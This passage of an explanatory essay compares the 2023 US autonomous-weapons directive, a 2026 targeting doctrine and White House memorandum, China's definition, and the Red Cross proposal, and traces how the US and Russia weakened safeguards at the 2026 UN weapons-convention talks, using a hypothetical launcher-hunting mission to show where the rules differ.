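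The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some of which help identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles.

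The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. So the survey doesn't show that any weapon broke the directive. But the directive does require monitoring for weapons that go through senior review. Without monitoring, nobody may notice when the enemy introduces a decoy that makes an excellent system unreliable.

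### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a new doctrine on choosing targets, which it has not published. Bloomberg obtained the document and quoted from it in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes a development from current practice, in which humans initiate actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

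The doctrine therefore expects humans to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, mainly for the sake of speed. But the passage is in a chapter about the future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. Other parts warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keep commanders responsible for following the laws of war. The document also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may well describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

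The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 focuses more on who controls military AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews after that, and called for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". It also told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.

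This rule would protect the launcher mission from a supplier that wanted to stop it at 17:40. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault couldn't switch the software off either, and would have to persuade the government to act. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a weapon in flight, provided the supplier can reach someone in the chain of command.

Within a week of the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

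The 90 days ended on 3 September, but officials were still revising the text late that month, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 directive remains the best public guide. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

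Just Security recommends that the Pentagon use the update to clarify what counts as a specific group of targets and how to classify AI agents that plan operations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise the directive might not cover the campaign agent, which decides which launcher matters and which aircraft to send, because the agent carries no missiles itself.

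### How China defines the problem

China has published nothing as detailed about its own weapons, but at the Geneva talks in 2018 it proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons with five features. Under this definition, the weapons are lethal, act with no human control at any point in the task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

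If a weapon must meet all five criteria in China's definition, the launcher aircraft fall outside it because a supervisor can recall them. Almost any weapon a commander might want would also fall outside it, since few commanders have a use for a machine that kills regardless of circumstances and can't be stopped. The definition could support a ban, but the ban would apply to hardly any real weapon. The American directive bans nothing but requires many weapons to go through testing and review.

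### What disappeared from the UN draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

In early September 2026 diplomats met to work on a draft text about autonomous weapons. On the last day, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in a closed session and got several safeguards removed, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site summarising a Washington Post report. The removed provisions had required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to take ethical considerations into account, and a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

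The report relied on three people familiar with the talks. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that the two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and made changes faster than small delegations could respond. Neither government gave the newspaper its reasons.

A government can waive or rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, and a treaty would take away some of that freedom. The American position is therefore compatible with the June memorandum, which requires reliable AI for the country's own forces. The draft was not binding, and careless attacks remain unlawful without the word "predictable" in it. But removing the word takes away a standard that other states could have used to challenge a weapon before anyone fired it.

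### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met again from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how that proposal shrank. Løvold favours a treaty and openly criticises the Russian and US governments.

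By Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The term "framework protocol" appeared on Friday, though delegates didn't seem to know what it meant. At about two on Saturday morning, the text read "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

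An expert group now has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity.

Both reactions are fair. The talks finally have a text to produce and a deadline, but Russia, which refused even to negotiate in November, can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and so can the United States. Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But a treaty written elsewhere would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States might stay out.

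### Is existing law enough?

American officials have long argued in these talks that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a commander who releases an autonomous weapon with no idea what it will hit is breaking them. On this view, a new agreement should explain how the existing rules apply, and a binding treaty is unnecessary.

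There are good arguments for this position. A crudely worded new rule could do harm. "Predictable" has several meanings, and a strict reading could rule out aircraft that choose randomly between two valleys, though the randomness protects them and endangers nobody. Requiring a human check before every strike would suit the launcher mission but not a ship's gun with five seconds to fire. Governments would also find it hard to verify that a rival's software complied. President Trump objects more broadly to international rules on AI, and told the UN in September that his country rejected a "globalist" scheme of control.

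The main weakness of relying on existing law is that it requires commanders to judge an attack but does not specify how well they must be able to foresee its effects. Two governments could release equally unpredictable weapons and both claim to have complied. The convention's members have also agreed before that general rules were not enough, when they adopted a protocol in 1995 banning lasers designed to blind people permanently.

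The Red Cross wants a binding agreement that bans autonomous weapons if they are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has said that governments should limit the kinds of target and the time, area and scale of use, keep these weapons away from civilians, and ensure that humans supervise them and can intervene in time.

The ban on targeting people has a practical basis, because soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded become protected at once and a sensor may not recognise the change. A launcher does not change status in this way. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because all weapons are unpredictable to some degree, and a treaty would have to specify what failure rate testers must rule out. Otherwise, "unpredictable" could be as vague as "appropriate". The limits on time and area are less ambitious but would be much easier to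 check.

### Two texts and one launcher

The American directive and the Red Cross proposal would lead to different decisions in some situations but not in others.

| Situation | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off, nobody can say what else the aircraft might hit. | Senior officials decide whether the tests show an acceptable risk. | The force may not use them. |
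| The launcher leaves the set area while the link is down. | The aircraft break off. | The aircraft break off. |
| The link fails, and the aircraft then find the launcher inside the area. | They may fire if their approval covers attacks without a supervisor. | They hold fire, because nobody can intervene. |
| The commander wants the aircraft to hunt the launcher's crew on foot. | This is possible after senior review, within the laws of war. | The force may not do this. |
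| The convoy turns back, the link works, and nobody sends a recall. | The aircraft break off only if their software recognises that the commander's intention has changed. | The aircraft may fire if they are within their limits. |

The apparently clear difference in the first row may not exist in practice. Officials who took the directive's testing rules seriously would probably reject such aircraft, and a government that wanted them could tell the Red Cross that the aircraft were predictable enough.

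The two texts differ most when the link fails. In the earlier example, aircraft that carried on after losing contact made 81 strikes that headquarters still wanted and nine that it didn't. The directive would let a force accept the nine unwanted strikes to get the other 81, as long as it had tested the aircraft and set limits before launch. Under the Red Cross proposal, the force would have to give up all 90 strikes, and an enemy with a jammer could protect the launcher every time.

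In the last row, the aircraft will probably fire under either text, because the launcher is a lawful target inside the set area and the supervisor could have stopped the attack. Both texts require a means for humans to intervene or limits on what the weapon does on its own, but someone at headquarters still has to remember to cancel the order.
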